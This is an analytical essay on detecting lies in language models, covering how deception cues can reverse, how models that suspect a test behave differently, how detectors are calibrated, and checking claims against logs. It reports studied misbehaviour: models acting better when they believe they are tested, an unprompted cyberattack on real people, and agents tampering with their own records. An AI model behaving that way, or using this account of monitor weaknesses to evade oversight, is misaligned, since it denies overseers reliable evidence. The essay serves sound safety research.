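That is a good reason to ignore research on blinking and vocal pitch, but a weaker reason to ignore reversals caused by the task. The word "I" was a sign of truth in American essays and a sign of lying in hotel reviews, probably because the writers had different things to prove, which doesn't involve arousal.

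Detail in a model's answer could likewise be a sign of lying in one case and of honesty in another. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a report and the file won't open. An honest answer is one sentence long, while a dishonest one contains invented findings and figures. If the file opens but the model reads only the first page and pretends to have read the rest, the dishonest summary is vague about most of the report, while an honest one covers all of it.

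The argument doesn't depend on studies of people, because probes have already reversed on language models. Von Klinski and colleagues found this when the true answer broke a rule. Their result is more direct evidence than studies of human liars, which are mainly useful here for suggesting causes to look for. But most detectors tested on unfamiliar lies only became less accurate, so a reversal is a real possibility but not the usual result.

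### What a reversal does to an alarm

Suppose that a monitor gives every output a score, and that lies score half a standard deviation higher than honest outputs on average (*d* = 0.5). Both kinds of output follow bell curves of the same width. The operator wants to flag only 5% of honest outputs, which puts the cut-off 1.645 standard deviations above the honest average. The monitor then catches this share of lies:

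$$1 - \Phi(1.645 - d)$$

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that falls below *x*. The table shows the results if 1% of outputs are lies.

| True effect in use | Lies caught | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Probability of a lie after an alarm | Probability of a lie without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, as in testing | 12.6% | 2.5 | 2.5% | 0.92% |
| 0 | 5.0% | 1 | 1.0% | 1.00% |
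| −0.5, reversed | 1.6% | 0.32 | 0.3% | 1.04% |

After a reversal, an alarm is evidence of honesty. An operator who concentrated on the flagged outputs would be looking where lies were rarest.

The operator couldn't tell from the number of alarms that the cue had reversed. In 100,000 outputs, the operator would expect 5,076 alarms if the cue held and 4,966 if it reversed, but chance can easily move the total by 100 in either direction.

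Reading the flagged outputs is more informative, if the reader can tell which ones are lies. Among 500 alarms, about 12 would be lies if the cue held and about two if it reversed. But there would also be about two if the cue held and only 0.13% of all outputs were lies. To rule that out, the operator also has to check a random sample of all outputs.

The stronger a detector is, the more lies it misses when its cues reverse. A monitor with an AUC of 0.90, or a *d* of about 1.8, would catch 57% of lies at the same cut-off, but only about three in 10,000 if the effect reversed.

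An alarm is still useful when there is a modest risk that the cue has reversed. If the operator thinks there is a 20% chance that an effect of 0.5 has become −0.5, the likelihood ratio of an alarm falls only from 2.5 to 2.1. The chance of reversal would have to reach about 69% before an alarm provided no evidence of lying. But the errors would be concentrated where the cue had reversed, and there the monitor would catch only about an eighth as many lies as expected until someone noticed.

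### Does training resemble practice?

When Hu and colleagues had people practise denying their own identity 360 times, the delay in lying almost disappeared. Training a model to deny something also involves repetition, and Cooney and colleagues found that several detectors did worse on lies that models were trained to tell than on lies they were prompted to tell. This is consistent with the idea that practice weakens cues, but the two sets of lies also differed in subject, so the training may not have caused the difference.

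Training can also change what a model believes, which practice presumably didn't do to the people in that experiment, who still knew their own names. A model trained to deny having a goal may come to deny it sincerely, in which case there is no lie to detect.

Some AI models can skip steps in their written reasoning, as practised people can. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working, including ones that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed at most six-minute problems. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning has less evidence if the model no longer needs to write it down. This general gain in ability, which is not practice at lying, would weaken a cue in the written reasoning without necessarily reversing it.

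In people, deliberate faking reversed the delay in lying, but practice did not. There is too little evidence to say whether any ordinary kind of training reverses a model's cues to deception. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes training by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research that was meant to stop models acting covertly. The training reduced the covert behaviour the researchers observed, but it also made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from models recognising the test.

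### Models that suspect a test

In 96% of episodes in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. Considering the possibility doesn't mean the model believed it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure from Anthropic's own audit. Using interpretability tools, Anthropic found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

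Models seem to suspect a test much less often in ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite earlier work in which Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. A monitor may therefore be calibrated on a model that suspects a test, then used on one that doesn't.

This matters because suspicion of being tested sometimes changes a model's behaviour. Covert behaviour increased when OpenAI and Apollo Research suppressed models' reasoning about their situation, and decreased when they added reasoning about being tested. peralice put Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line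 barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, which fell from 57% to 53%.

The comparison used a single environment and took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative. They probably also apply to Mythos 5.2, because it shares an underlying model with Fable 5.2 and differs in its safeguards, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

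If half of all runs included the line about a benchmark, its likelihood ratio for a shortcut would be 0.92 with Fable 5.1 and 0.29 with Fable 5.2. The line would be almost useless as a cue for the first version but fairly strong evidence of good behaviour for the second. A monitor might even learn the opposite, that talk of tests goes with lying, if most of the lies in its training data came from artificial scenarios.

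Suspicion can accompany worse behaviour too. During an AISI security test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, attempted a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, 2026). That belief may have made it more willing to attack, or it may only have been an excuse. Either way, researchers can't correct test results by assuming that suspicion always improves behaviour. cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing little or nothing about the direction or size of suspicion's effect on Mythos 5.2.

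Even if a cue keeps its direction, suspicion can change how likely an alarm is to indicate a lie. In an example by Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of test cases, below a limit of 10%, but in 25% of cases in use. If these were rates of lying, an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 2.5 would mean a 12% chance of a lie in the test and a 45% chance in use.

A model that lies in a test is capable of lying, whether or not it suspected it was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. Good behaviour in a test, however, does not show that the model will behave well in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that test awareness is more common than the company believes among the limitations of its own assessment.

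The problem extends beyond one company. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

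### Calibrating for each model and task

Researchers can measure a cue's direction again for every model and task, much as an interviewer might establish a baseline for each person. This is far easier with models than with people, because researchers can rerun a model, read its activations and question it again from the same starting point. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) reported that monitoring improved when researchers asked a model follow-up questions and gave the monitor the reasoning behind the model's replies.

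For a moderate cue (*d* = 0.5), 22 verified lies and 22 honest outputs are enough to find the right direction 95% of the time. A company that uses five models on 20 tasks each would have to check 100 combinations, so it would need 2,200 verified lies and would still get about five directions wrong. Getting each direction right 99.9% of the time would take about 77 lies per combination, and the company would have to repeat the work for a model whenever it adopted a new version.

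Rerunning the model on the same question adds less information than it appears to, because the answers resemble one another. If they correlate at 0.2, 100 answers to one question carry about as much information as five answers to different questions. To generalise to a task, researchers need many questions and many kinds of reason to lie.

Lies from ordinary use cost more. If 1% of outputs are lies, someone has to verify about 2,200 outputs to find 22 of them.

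Researchers need even more episodes when a model suspects a test. Suppose a model considers whether it is being tested in 96% of episodes and lies in 5% of the rest. Researchers would have to run 11,000 episodes to collect 22 lies from episodes without signs of suspicion. Suspicion could still have affected some of those lies, because models don't always put it into words, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5.

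Calibration also depends on knowing which outputs were lies. AISI had a similar difficulty with a monitor for cheating in evaluations. Its researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then used cheating found by hand to estimate how much it missed. They warned that their results were a lower bound. Cases found by hand are probably easier to detect, so a monitor may miss more in use than such a check suggests.

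### Reporting the direction on every test set

Developers can also publish a detector's result on every set of lies they tested, including the direction of each result. This takes almost no extra work because they have already calculated the numbers.

An average score can hide a reversal. A detector with an AUC of 0.80 on nine test sets and 0.20 on the tenth averages 0.74, which looks respectable. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove a related point about averaging a model's behaviour across tests and use. A model that always misbehaves in one and never in the other has the same average as a model that misbehaves half the time in both, so the average cannot distinguish them.

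Developers should decide which direction of a cue indicates deception before they see the test results. If they choose whichever direction works better on each test set, a score of 0.20 becomes 0.80 and the results no longer show that the cue reversed, as could happen in Hartwig and Bond's synthesis of human cues.

Publishing results also lets outsiders compare one version of a model with the next. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers regularly disclose a small set of indicators for written reasoning, so that independent evaluators can follow the trend and developers have more reason to keep reasoning readable. These disclosures could also include the direction of each deception cue.

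This remedy covers only the lies someone has thought to test. A detector that gets the direction right on 30 published test sets can still reverse on a kind of lie that none of them contains. Companies may also leave out the test sets that make their detectors look bad, unless someone else chooses the sets.

### Checking statements against logs and facts

If a model says it ran a test and the test passed, a monitor can look for the test in the log, whether or not the model hedged. A contradiction between the statement and the log would be evidence of honesty only if the log contradicted honest statements more often than false ones.

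Such a check can also be much more informative than a cue. Suppose that logs contradict 90% of lies and, because of recording errors, 1% of honest statements, which gives a likelihood ratio of 90. If 1% of outputs are lies, a contradicted statement has a 48% chance of being a lie, compared with 2.5% for one flagged by the cue-based alarm.

Fable 5.2's runs show why it is worth checking a model's code against what the model says about it. An automatic grader had flagged some of the runs as cheating. After skimming them, peralice concluded from what the model had written that the grader was at fault. A closer look showed that the model's solutions used slightly different numbers from the ones it had claimed, and that the difference mattered.

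Logs can also expose misconduct that involves no lie. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Even a perfect lie detector would not have flagged that answer, because it was not a lie.

A company may have too many transcripts for people to review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched for more cases after three incidents in which Claude models had entered real companies' systems during security tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no further cases of similar severity. At one minute per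 transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to review the flagged transcripts, so a company has little choice but to use a model, which can make mistakes of its own.

Many lies can't be checked against a record. No log records whether a model believes the opinion it expresses or intends to keep a promise. Checking for false statements also misses deception that uses true statements. When a record does contradict a statement, it shows only that the statement is false, not whether the model lied or made an honest mistake. Operators may want to know about both, but they call for different responses.

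Developers need to keep logs that the monitored system can't change. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own records, although their reasoning remained transparent in those cases. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. But it expects that monitors that see only action logs or written reasoning may reliably detect less misbehaviour in future.

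Operators can calibrate a cue for a particular model and task using statements that they know from logs to be false. They would then want to apply the cue to statements they can't check against logs, such as what the model intends to do next. But the model may word those lies differently, and the operators couldn't use logs to find out whether the cue had reversed.
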